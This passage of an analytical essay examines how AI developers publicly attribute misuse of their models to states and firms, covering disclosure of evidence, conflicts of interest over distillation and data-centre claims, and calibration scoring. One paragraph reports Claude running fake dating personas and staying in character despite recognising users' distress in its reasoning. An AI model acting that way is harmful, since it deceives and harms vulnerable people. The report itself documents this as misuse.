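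Anthropic took the opposite approach with GTG-10007, the hacking group in Changsha, publishing biographical details about its two student members but no list of indicators. These details bear on who the group might work for, but readers can't confirm them because Anthropic reasonably withheld the students' names. A company that worries it was a target also can't use them to search its logs.

### APT1, Sony and GRIZZLY STEPPE

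Mandiant disclosed far more in its February 2013 report on APT1, the campaign it traced to Unit 61398 of China's army. It released more than 3,000 indicators and separately argued who the intruders were. Mandiant had watched them connect to their attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97% of those sessions they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to Simplified Chinese. It also published a China Telecom document about fibre-optic lines for the unit and traced several of the hackers' online personas, including UglyGorilla.

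Outsiders could look up the domain registrations and the personas' old forum posts, and victims could search for the indicators, but they had to trust Mandiant about the 1,905 connections. Mandiant also stated an alternative, in which a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was running a similar campaign just outside the unit's gates. It deserves credit for stating one, but the one it picked sounds absurd. A different Chinese agency in Shanghai, or a contractor, would have been a more serious alternative. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr criticised Mandiant for failing to test enough competing explanations.

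China's Defence Ministry also rejected Mandiant's report, so publishing evidence doesn't necessarily persuade the accused. But the ministry had to address specific evidence, arguing that internet addresses prove little because hackers often hijack them. Readers could weigh that objection against the rest of Mandiant's evidence. Lin Jian could dismiss the GTG-1002 attribution in a sentence because Anthropic had published no evidence for him to explain away. Mandiant's attribution gained support in 2014, when American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers, including a man they identified as UglyGorilla, although no court has tried them.

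In December 2014, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures that had destroyed data and leaked internal emails. Its statement gave three reasons: the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, some of the infrastructure overlapped with earlier North Korean activity, and the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media in 2013. The FBI said it couldn't share everything because it had to protect its sources and methods.

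Security firms had samples of the malware and could examine the similarities in the code, but they couldn't check the overlap in infrastructure because the FBI didn't identify the North Korean addresses. Several experts were unconvinced, and the security firm Norse blamed a group that it said included a former Sony employee. The FBI's director, James Comey, responded in January 2015 that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and had connected from addresses that only North Koreans used. This was much stronger evidence than similar code, but the public couldn't check it.

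In 2016, without access to the FBI's secret evidence, Novetta and several other security firms used malware samples to connect the Sony attackers to a long series of other attacks, which made a disgruntled employee an unlikely culprit. The firms said their findings could support the FBI's conclusion but couldn't by themselves identify a country. The Justice Department published a much more detailed case in 2018, when it charged a North Korean programmer and described the email and social media accounts that investigators had used to connect him to the attack. Evidently, the government could by then release some of the information that had been too sensitive in 2014.

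In December 2016, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on GRIZZLY STEPPE, the US government's name for Russian hacking around that year's election. The report, which went by the same name, blamed Russian intelligence services and listed hundreds of internet addresses for companies to look for. Wordfence, a firm that protects websites, found that about 15% of the addresses were exits from Tor, an anonymity network that anyone can use. It also found that a malware sample was an outdated version of a tool freely available online. Russian hackers may have used those addresses and that tool, but many other people had used them too.

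The indicators soon caused a false alarm. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, found that one of its laptops had connected to an address on the list, and the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and the newspaper corrected its story. It later reported that an employee had apparently set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account. Publishing indicators without explaining what they mean can therefore lead readers to make a new, false attribution.

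The best public evidence about the hacking during the 2016 US election came in July 2018, when an indictment of 12 Russian military intelligence officers gave names, units and dates. The hundreds of IP addresses that the US government published in 2016 supported the accusation less than a few well-explained facts might have.

### Should there be a rule?

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), Eichensehr argues that when a government publicly blames another state for a cyberattack, international law should require it to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. Governments would not have to prove their case or publish all they know. The requirement would help researchers expose false accusations and help everyone learn how states behave online, which matters because customary international law develops partly from what states do. The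 United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have opposed such a requirement.

International law of this kind would bind governments, not Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers could still adopt the standard voluntarily, and it suits them in one respect, because it focuses on what outsiders can check. Nobody outside the company could compare a long extract from a chat log with anything, even if it impressed readers. A server address or a distinctive phrase that also appeared on social media would be much more useful. Anthropic's original report on GTG-1002 would fail the standard. Klein's and Graham's later explanations come closer, but they still include no detail that an outsider could match with separate records.

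The security researchers Egloff and Smeets are more doubtful about general rules. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), they argue that more attribution is not always better, and that governments should publicly attribute attacks only as part of a strategy with a consistent goal, assessing the risks case by case. If the same reasoning applies to evidence, a government that wants companies to block an attack should focus on indicators, while one that wants allies to support sanctions should focus on who was responsible.

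If disclosure is decided case by case, an accuser with poor evidence can always find a reason to withhold it. But asking what the attribution is for is a useful test. Anthropic said that it published the GTG-1002 case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. It could have done that by describing "a well-resourced espionage group", without mentioning China. Once it named a state, readers used the report for other purposes. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner cited the attack as a reason not to sell advanced chips to China. When an attribution may influence a decision like that, the decision-makers need reasons to believe the attribution, whether or not the developer published it for that purpose.

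A third proposal is to have an outside body make the attribution. In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a global consortium of technical and policy experts that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. Governments would not be members, so that nobody could dismiss the findings as one state's propaganda. The consortium would work at the request of victims and with their cooperation.

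Such a consortium would have more credibility than an AI company that investigates its own customers, but it would depend on that company for nearly all the evidence, because the prompts and account records exist nowhere else. A victim could let the consortium examine its network, but not the attacker's conversations with Claude. The consortium would also be slow and expensive, so it might suit the one or two most serious accusations a year but not the dozens of cases in an ordinary threat report.

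### Reasons to withhold evidence

Privacy is probably the best reason to disclose less, because much of a developer's evidence is other people's text. The operators of GTG-20006 stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the contents of mailboxes, and Claude helped to organise it. Publishing the logs could expose the victims a second time. If the attribution is wrong, the developer may also publish an innocent customer's conversations. Other customers may then wonder whether their own chats could be published.

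Disclosing evidence can also reveal detection methods. An actor who learns which server connected its accounts will stop using that server. But this concern is weaker when investigators have discussed the type of evidence publicly for years. American prosecutors cited lunch breaks in 2014, so Graham revealed little when he mentioned them in 2025. Secrecy also can't be why Anthropic left its reasons for the attribution out of the GTG-1002 report, because Klein described most of them to a journalist within days.

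A company that has just discovered an intrusion may want to stay silent while it repairs its systems, and publicity could bring lawsuits or more attackers. Anthropic was therefore right not to name the 30 targets without their permission. One or two might have agreed to confirm that an attack took place, which would have answered critics who doubted the whole story. But victims often can't identify their attackers, so their confirmation might add little to the attribution.

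Legal risk can be a reason to disclose either more evidence or less. In England, a developer that a company sues for libel has to prove that its accusation was true if it relies on truth as a defence, and the company's lawyers may attack anything the developer published. In the United States, an opinion is generally easier to defend if the writer sets out the true facts behind it. A bare accusation can imply that the developer has secret evidence, which it may then have to produce in court.

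### Ways to disclose

| Option | What a reader can verify | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the types of evidence | Whether the evidence would support the claim if the developer has described it correctly | That it exists, and that the developer hasn't omitted contrary evidence |
| Redacted exhibits | Whether the developer has interpreted them reasonably, and whether details match public sources | That they are genuine and typical |
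| Indicators | Whether the same activity appears in the reader's own records | Usually, everything about who was responsible |
| Confidential review by outside experts | Who reviewed the evidence and what they concluded | That the experts were independent and saw everything relevant |
| Review by a rival developer | Whether a company with separate records agrees | That the rival looked carefully and had no reason to agree or disagree |

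Summarizing the types of evidence is easy enough that a developer should hardly ever name a government or a company without doing so. For GTG-1002, four sentences could have covered what Klein told CyberScoop. Readers would then have seen that the attribution to China rested partly on office hours, and they could have asked about the holiday in November. A summary that includes only supporting evidence can still mislead, so it should also mention any evidence against the attribution.

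Redacted exhibits let readers judge the interpretation as well. Anthropic could have published a chart of GTG-1002's activity by date and hour without revealing any prompts, victims or servers. The best exhibits contain something that outsiders can find independently, like the unusual hashtag that OpenAI quoted from a Chinese user's status report and then found on several platforms. Readers can repeat that search to check the posts themselves, although they still have to trust OpenAI about the status report.

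A developer that publishes indicators should explain what each one is and how widely people use it. It should label a server that only one group has ever controlled differently from a Tor exit, which many people share, and should say so if it doesn't know which it has. GTG-50020, one of the criminal actors in Anthropic's September report, used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household connections. If a developer lists the address of one of these connections without a warning, readers may blame the household.

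Outside experts can look at evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic has said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. This kind of access is therefore possible in principle. Reviewers of an attribution would need to see the evidence both for and against it, and have permission to publish any disagreement.

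How much a favourable review should persuade readers depends on how often the reviewers approve attributions that are wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that an unexplained attribution is right, which makes the odds 7 to 3. An expert panel then endorses it. If the panel endorses 95% of correct attributions and 30% of wrong ones, the odds become

7/3 × 0.95/0.30 ≈ 7.4

or a probability of about 88%. If the panel endorses 80% of wrong ones, perhaps because it sees only a selection of the evidence, the odds are

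7/3 × 0.95/0.80 ≈ 2.8

and the probability rises only to about 73%. Nobody would know these rates exactly, but a panel could at least publish how many attributions it has reviewed and how many it has rejected or asked the developer to weaken. If it has never objected to anything, readers should pay little attention to its approval.

A rival developer is the only reviewer on the list that might have relevant account records of its own. Many actors use several models, so OpenAI or Google might find the same email address or server in its own logs, along with a document that identifies the actor's employer. Anthropic says it shared GTG-1002's indicators with other leading AI labs, so developers already share this kind of information privately. The missing step is a public statement from the recipient, such as "we found related accounts, and our evidence also points to China" or "we found related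 accounts but couldn't tell who ran them".

If the rival finds nothing, readers learn little unless they know that the actor would probably have used the rival's model too. The rival might also be reluctant to criticise a company that will soon review its own attributions, or eager to embarrass a competitor. The developers would also have to exchange information about users, some of whom may be innocent. They could limit this by comparing only a few identifiers, such as scrambled versions of email addresses, before sharing any conversations. That would be enough to establish that both companies had banned the same actor, but somebody at the second company would have to read the evidence to test whether a government was behind the misuse.

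## How should readers weigh attributions that serve the developer's interests?

In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of copying its models, and OpenAI described Chinese operations against the data centres that AI companies need. Both companies stood to gain if people believed them. That is little reason to think they were wrong, since a burglary victim also has an interest in seeing the burglar convicted. But a company's interests can influence which findings it publishes and how it interprets them. In both cases, the claims that helped the company most went further than its best-supported claims.

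### Anthropic and its competitors

Developers often make smaller versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't allow competitors to distill Claude, and it doesn't offer Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report accused seven. Two days earlier, three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) had named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation.

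| Company | Exchanges, February | Exchanges, September | Daily average, September | In US advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May–July | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July | 250,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Yes |
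| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | No |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | | Yes |

The daily averages assume that the May–July figures cover all 92 days. Alibaba's total is about twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily rate is only about twice as high. Anthropic gave no period for the February figures, so readers can't tell how fast anyone's activity grew. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs, accounted for under 1% of the February total.

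The September totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek may also combine two kinds of activity. Anthropic says that both companies secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. If the totals include exchanges that nobody saved, part of what Anthropic counts as "distillation attacks" was a company passing off a rival's answers as its own, which would still break Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

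Anthropic explained its attributions better in February than in September. It cited IP addresses, infrastructure, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and matched the timing of MiniMax's activity to the company's public product roadmap. Outsiders can't check the metadata, but it is the right kind of evidence for identifying an employer.

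In September, Anthropic wrote at length about what the labs had done but said little about how it had identified them. For example, it said that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with "no obvious links" to MiniMax, but didn't explain how it had found the connection. It inferred that MiniMax had set up the service to collect training data, partly because the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An ordinary reseller might also sell only those models, since people in China can easily get Chinese models elsewhere.

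Shared resellers make these attributions harder. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out who was behind each request, not just each account. Assigning requests to the wrong company could greatly change the volume attributed to each one, even if all the companies were guilty.

Anthropic applied "high confidence" to the September campaigns as a group. If each of the seven attributions independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven were right would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Some presumably deserve more confidence than others, and a separate rating for each would show which.

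The high confidence also doesn't cover the claim that helps Anthropic most. In February the company argued that Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that this strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Evidence that DeepSeek's staff sent 150,000 requests doesn't show how much those requests improved DeepSeek's models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that modern training has so many stages that the effect of any one source is hard to isolate. For example, if a lab used GPT to help train a small tool for cleaning up documents, then trained a new model on the cleaned documents, it is unclear whether that model would count as distilled from GPT.

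The conclusion about chips is also debatable, because export controls may achieve less than their supporters hope if a lab can make up for scarce chips by copying. Yet some readers accepted the whole argument. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy forum, cited the February disclosures and said it was "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone.

### Replies, and the US advisory

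The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs had responded to the February accusations when it published, and according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise innocent clients to say nothing too.

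China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and accused Washington of tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security". The ministry had answered an earlier accusation about Moonshot in much the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The ministry has its own interest in protecting Chinese companies, and its reply to the advisory didn't address the alleged fake accounts, which can't be excused by distillation being common.

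The US advisory would strongly support Anthropic if the agencies had found the evidence themselves. But they don't say whether their list of the models each company copied came from their own intelligence or from the developers. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the relevant authorities, so the agencies probably had some of its data. The US government had also followed Anthropic's choice of names before. In April, GMA Network reported on a State Department cable about distillation that mentioned the same three labs as Anthropic's February post.

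The agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's findings, though. They named StepFun, which Anthropic hadn't, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which Anthropic's account of Moonshot doesn't mention. Several developers may have contributed. That would be better than relying on one, because each has its own records, but they all compete with the same Chinese companies.

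The agencies also said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Account records would seldom show what officials in Beijing knew, so this claim must come from the agencies' own intelligence or from an inference. The claim is also modest, because a government that knows about an activity and does nothing belongs in Healey's "state-ignored" category, which is far short of directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* turned this into a stronger claim by calling the practice "tacitly encouraged".

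Some details in the advisory can't be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic only released that model in late September 2025. They also included GPT-oss-20b in their list for Moonshot, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model and build on it under an open licence. These mistakes don't clear either company, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as a careful second investigation.

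### OpenAI and the data centres

OpenAI described two clusters in its June 2026 report. The first, "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy.

OpenAI had good evidence that both were covert influence operations. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. The first group posed as Americans and uploaded a report on its strategy for influencing opinion. A user in the second group called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments, and asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI judged that both groups likely originated in China, but said it could not establish the "precise institutional affiliation" of the second group's operators.

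The evidence that the second operation attacked OpenAI itself is thinner. A set of X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to rely on their public behaviour. The accounts repeatedly interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI concluded that they were likely part of one network. That is plausible, though a company that sells reposts to several clients could produce the same pattern. OpenAI also called the claims about user data "entirely false" without explaining how it had checked, and although it is in the best position to know, it also has the most to lose if the claims are true.

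OpenAI said openly that the operations achieved little. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because the activity stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no visible engagement. It did not assign the data-centre cluster a category, but it found no evidence of meaningful breakout.

OpenAI still drew large political conclusions. It called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and warned that such themes could help Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI. But it thought the data-centre operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, and it published no instruction from anyone in Beijing. It also pointed out that the attack on OpenAI followed a Communist Party meeting in October 2025 that made AI a priority. However, China has had a national plan to lead the world in AI since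 2017, so an attack at almost any time since then would have fitted that goal.

Both groups also did much else. The first harassed Chinese dissidents, and the second attacked Israel and wrote for audiences in Italy, Japan and Taiwan. OpenAI could have described them just as accurately as general propaganda operations that sometimes mentioned AI. It titled the report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and did not mention in it that OpenAI itself needs data centres.

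Five days before the report came out, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups blamed China for opposition to data centres. The groups couldn't say how many posts came from China, and the examples they gave came from accounts in places such as Bangladesh and Poland. Opponents replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. A Gallup poll in May had found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

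Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's head of threat investigations, tried to prevent a misunderstanding by telling reporters that the debate over data centres already existed and that OpenAI saw no sign the operators had succeeded, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR he had not found much Chinese activity on the subject. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported near the top that the campaigns didn't seem to have worked, but the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) implies that they did. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, presented the findings alongside Senator Tom Cotton's request for a Justice Department investigation into China-linked propagandists and opinion on data centres.

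### How true reports can mislead

Suppose a developer finds 40 influence operations in a year, and 10 of them support its political arguments. It publishes 8 of those 10 and 6 of the other 30. Every report may be accurate, but 57% of the published cases support the developer's arguments, compared with 25% of the cases it found. Nobody outside the company can correct for this without knowing about the 26 unpublished cases.

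A developer's interests can also affect how certain it sounds. On the US intelligence scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%. If staff publish welcome attributions once they reach 55% but hold back awkward ones until they reach 75%, they can honestly call both "likely", but the welcome ones will be wrong more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people ask fewer questions about a conclusion they like.

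Evidence suggests that security firms' reports omit threats in a way that fits the firms' commercial interests. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined 700 threat reports published between 2009 and 2019, 629 of them from commercial firms and the rest from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to activists, journalists or others in civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. The researchers argued that firms concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims because such reports also serve as advertising, while activists can rarely pay for expensive protection. Deibert runs the Citizen Lab, which investigates attacks on civil society, so he also has an interest in this conclusion, but others can check the counts.

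In a newer and much larger study, *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract data from 13,308 threat reports spanning two decades. They also found skewed reporting. Firms differed markedly in the countries and industries they covered, and there was usually little overlap between any two firms. Some of this is probably innocent, since a firm with mostly European customers will see mostly attacks on Europeans. Whatever the reason, readers who rely on one firm get a partial picture.

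AI developers' reports probably have different gaps from those of security firms. Developers can see what all their users do, whoever the victims are, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published many cases about dissidents. They have more reason to keep quiet about misuse by a large customer or by a government they hope to sell to. Readers can't tell from the reports whether such cases have been left out.

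### When the developer is the only witness

Readers can't simply ignore attributions that serve a developer's interests, because often nobody else could have made them. In its September report, Anthropic argued that AI providers will increasingly see threats that even governments can't. In one of its biology cases, a scientist used Claude to write progress reports on a state research programme, and an outside investigator would have had little chance of seeing the drafts. When someone copies a model through distillation, the likely witnesses are the developer, the copier and perhaps a reseller, and the last two have good reasons to stay silent.

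A victim's interest in making an accusation also comes partly from the offence itself. Anthropic would want to expose a competitor that had copied Claude, so its eagerness to accuse Alibaba is what we'd expect if Alibaba did it. The accusation is plausible for another reason too, because copying saves money. Toner, a researcher who left OpenAI's board in 2023, told a US Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies (Toner, 2026).

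Readers should discount some parts of a report more than others. When OpenAI admits that hardly anyone saw the posts, readers can mostly believe it, because a bigger audience would have made a better story for the company. They should ask for more evidence when OpenAI says what Beijing was trying to achieve. Similarly, Anthropic's explanation of how it traced DeepSeek's accounts deserves more weight than its views on what made DeepSeek's models good.

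### What could reduce the problem?

A developer can easily declare its interests. Anthropic could have begun its distillation section with "We compete with these companies and support export controls that would restrict them." In February it stated its support for export controls, but as part of its argument, not as a warning to readers. Declarations may not help much, though. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than advisers who kept it secret, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Unlike those advisers, a developer's investigators have reputations to protect, but readers of a declaration still have to guess how much to discount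 the developer's claims.

Separating investigators from policy and marketing staff deals with the cause more directly. In 2003 American regulators imposed a similar separation on large investment banks, whose analysts had recommended the shares of companies that the banks wanted as clients. At a developer, the investigators could settle the attribution, the probability and the title before the policy team saw the draft. The policy team could then publish its conclusions separately, under its own name. OpenAI published the June report under "Global Affairs", which is also the name of its policy department. This doesn't show that policy staff influenced the findings, but the report combines an investigation with an argument for "democratic AI", and readers can't tell who wrote which part. Even with a strict separation, investigators would still work for a company that they presumably want to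 succeed.

Outside reviewers can test whether the evidence supports a particular claim, but they would miss biased selection if they saw only the cases the developer chose to publish. They would also need a list of the cases it left out, with the reasons.

Publishing cases that don't help the company is useful too, and Anthropic has done so. Its September report describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

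A developer could publish an occasional embarrassing case to make its other attributions look more credible. A rule set in advance would be harder to exploit. For example, the developer could commit to listing every influence operation above a certain size, with one line on each operation's suspected country, target and reach, and a full account of only the most important ones. It could leave out names where the evidence was weak. Readers could then see how many operations had nothing to do with the developer's competitors or political aims, though they would still have to trust the developer to list them all.

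## Can a developer's stated certainty be checked against outcomes?

A record of which attributions proved true would show whether a developer calls convenient ones "likely" on weaker evidence than awkward ones, which readers can't otherwise see. Weather forecasters have long kept such records, and so have a few intelligence analysts. Such a record is harder to keep for attributions of misuse, because nobody may ever learn who ran the accounts.

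### Scoring a record

One way to check a developer's record is to draw a calibration curve. This means grouping its past claims by stated probability, then plotting that probability on the horizontal axis and the share of each group that proved true on the vertical axis. If the developer is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If only 75% of its "90%" claims proved true, that point falls below the diagonal and the developer is overconfident.

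The Brier score reduces the record to a single number, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A perfect record scores 0, and a developer that said 50% every time would score 0.25.

Suppose a developer states 20 claims at 90%, and 15 prove right. It states another 20 at 70%, and 14 prove right.

- Claims at 90%: (15 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.21
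- Claims at 70%: (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21

Both groups have a Brier score of 0.21, but only the first is overconfident, so the scores alone would not reveal the problem. Each score is the sum of two parts. One is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share that proved true, which is 0.15², or 0.0225, for the first group and zero for the second. The other depends only on how mixed the outcomes were, and is 0.1875 for the first group and 0.21 for the second.

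A developer can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell its strong cases from its weak ones. For example, if 70% of its suspicions are right, it could write "70%" beside every one. Researchers call the ability to separate true claims from false ones "discrimination".

Luck also matters a lot in a record this small. The 95% interval for 15 right out of 20 is about 53% to 89%, which just excludes 90%, but another standard method gives 51% to 91%, which includes it. The second group's apparently perfect calibration is just as uncertain, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 48% to 85%. If 150 of 200 claims proved right, the interval would shrink to about 69% to 80%, and the overconfidence would be clear.

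A developer that publishes dozens of cases a year could reach 200 claims fairly soon by counting several claims per case, but claims from the same case aren't independent. If the developer is wrong about an actor's employer, it is probably also wrong about who gave the employer its orders.

### Why a confidence level can't be scored

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that there is no reliable way to know whether "high confidence" means a probability nearer 70% or 90%. If 15 of a developer's 20 "high confidence" claims prove right, its record is good if it meant 70% but poor if it meant 90%. Sophos defines the term by the quality of the sources and reasoning, so even a run of false claims wouldn't strictly contradict its "high confidence" ratings.

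An outsider could check whether high-confidence claims prove true more often than low-confidence ones. It would be alarming if they didn't. But this would only test whether the developer can separate stronger claims from weaker ones, not whether its confidence is calibrated, so that claims made with 90% confidence prove true about 90% of the time.

Assigning probabilities to a report after it is written doesn't work well. In one American study, people read intelligence reports and estimated the probability that each report implied. According to a commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. The readers may partly have been scoring their own opinions, though some correlation is natural because a reader and a report can both be right.

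### What forecasters' records show

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 numerical forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division recorded what happened.

The analysts did very well. They put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have given a worse score of 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Their probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes calculated that moving the probabilities further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, would have cut this gap to about 5 points.

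They warned other organisations not to copy this correction without first studying their own records. An AI developer would have particular reason to be careful, because the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials, which may have made them cautious, whereas a company that publishes research has a reason to sound sure. For *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (2025), Van der Horst, Kho and colleagues interviewed 20 experts who investigate ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One analyst said that companies mark findings as high confidence when they are far from certain, because they think a lower rating discredits their research. This is only one person's view, but the pressure seems plausible.

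Forecasts expressed in words can also be scored if the words correspond to fixed numbers. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated terms such as "likely" into probabilities and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. But the researchers could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts they collected.

Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded into coarse categories. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores for 380 questions. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

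| Categories | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The losses in the last column are less dramatic than they look, because the best forecasters had Brier scores so close to zero that a small increase was a large percentage, and a few questions pulled up the average. With three categories, the best forecasters' median loss was 54.7%, compared with 7.3% for all forecasters.

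A developer that used the seven American probability terms as defined would lose very little information. It would lose more with three levels, because claims at 70% and 97% would both be "high".

Friedman and colleagues did the rounding themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which words the forecasters would have chosen. All the questions were about the future. The researchers expected people to make finer distinctions about past and present facts, so rounding would reduce accuracy more, but they had no data to test this.

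### When does the truth come out?

A forecast that a war will start within six months can be checked after six months, but there is no set date for learning who ran a cluster. Even Mandel and Barnes left out the judgments most like attributions, which were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. These made up about a quarter of the 3,881 judgments they collected, and the analysts gave them no numerical probabilities.

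The experts also couldn't clearly tell whether about 20% of the numerical forecasts had come true, usually because the wording wasn't precise enough. A claim as vague as "linked to the ministry" would be even harder to check.

An indictment can help settle a claim by naming people, employers and dates, as the American charges over the Sony and Olympic Destroyer attacks did. But it is still an accusation, and prosecutors may have relied on evidence from the company whose claim is being checked. A court may never test the evidence, because governments rarely charge their own hackers or those of their allies. One expert also told van der Horst and colleagues that ransomware criminals are often in countries without extradition treaties with the West, which can prevent a prosecution.

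Leaks can reveal who paid for the work, which account records seldom show. In February 2024, somebody put contracts, staff chats and other internal files online from I-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to state agencies. But leaks come from organisations with weak security or unhappy employees, and whoever leaks the files can remove or forge some of them. A developer that checked its claims only against leaks might learn a lot about its accuracy on contractors but little about its accuracy on intelligence agencies.

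Confessions are common in ransomware cases because the criminals name their group in the ransom note and can prove their involvement by decrypting a file. These confessions can still mislead, because state hackers sometimes imitate ransomware groups to hide their goals, according to one expert. Groups also change their names after governments sanction them, so whoever checks an attribution has to decide whether using the old name counts as an error. Propagandists have less reason to confess because they have no ransom to collect. If caught, they may falsely claim to have been following orders, which would make a wrong claim of state direction look right.

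Independent findings by another company may be the most useful source for checking claims about AI misuse, but they are less common than one might expect. Suarez-Roman and colleagues compared the actors covered by different publishers of threat reports. Among the 30 most prolific publishers, an average pair had both covered 23.4% of the actors that either had covered. Across all publishers, the figure was 1.3%. The real overlap could be higher, because companies often give the same actor different names.

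Many investigators also never try to identify the country behind an attack. For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners who deal with sophisticated, targeted hacking. One said naming China or Russia comes "right at the end, if at all", because clients mostly want the attackers out of their networks.

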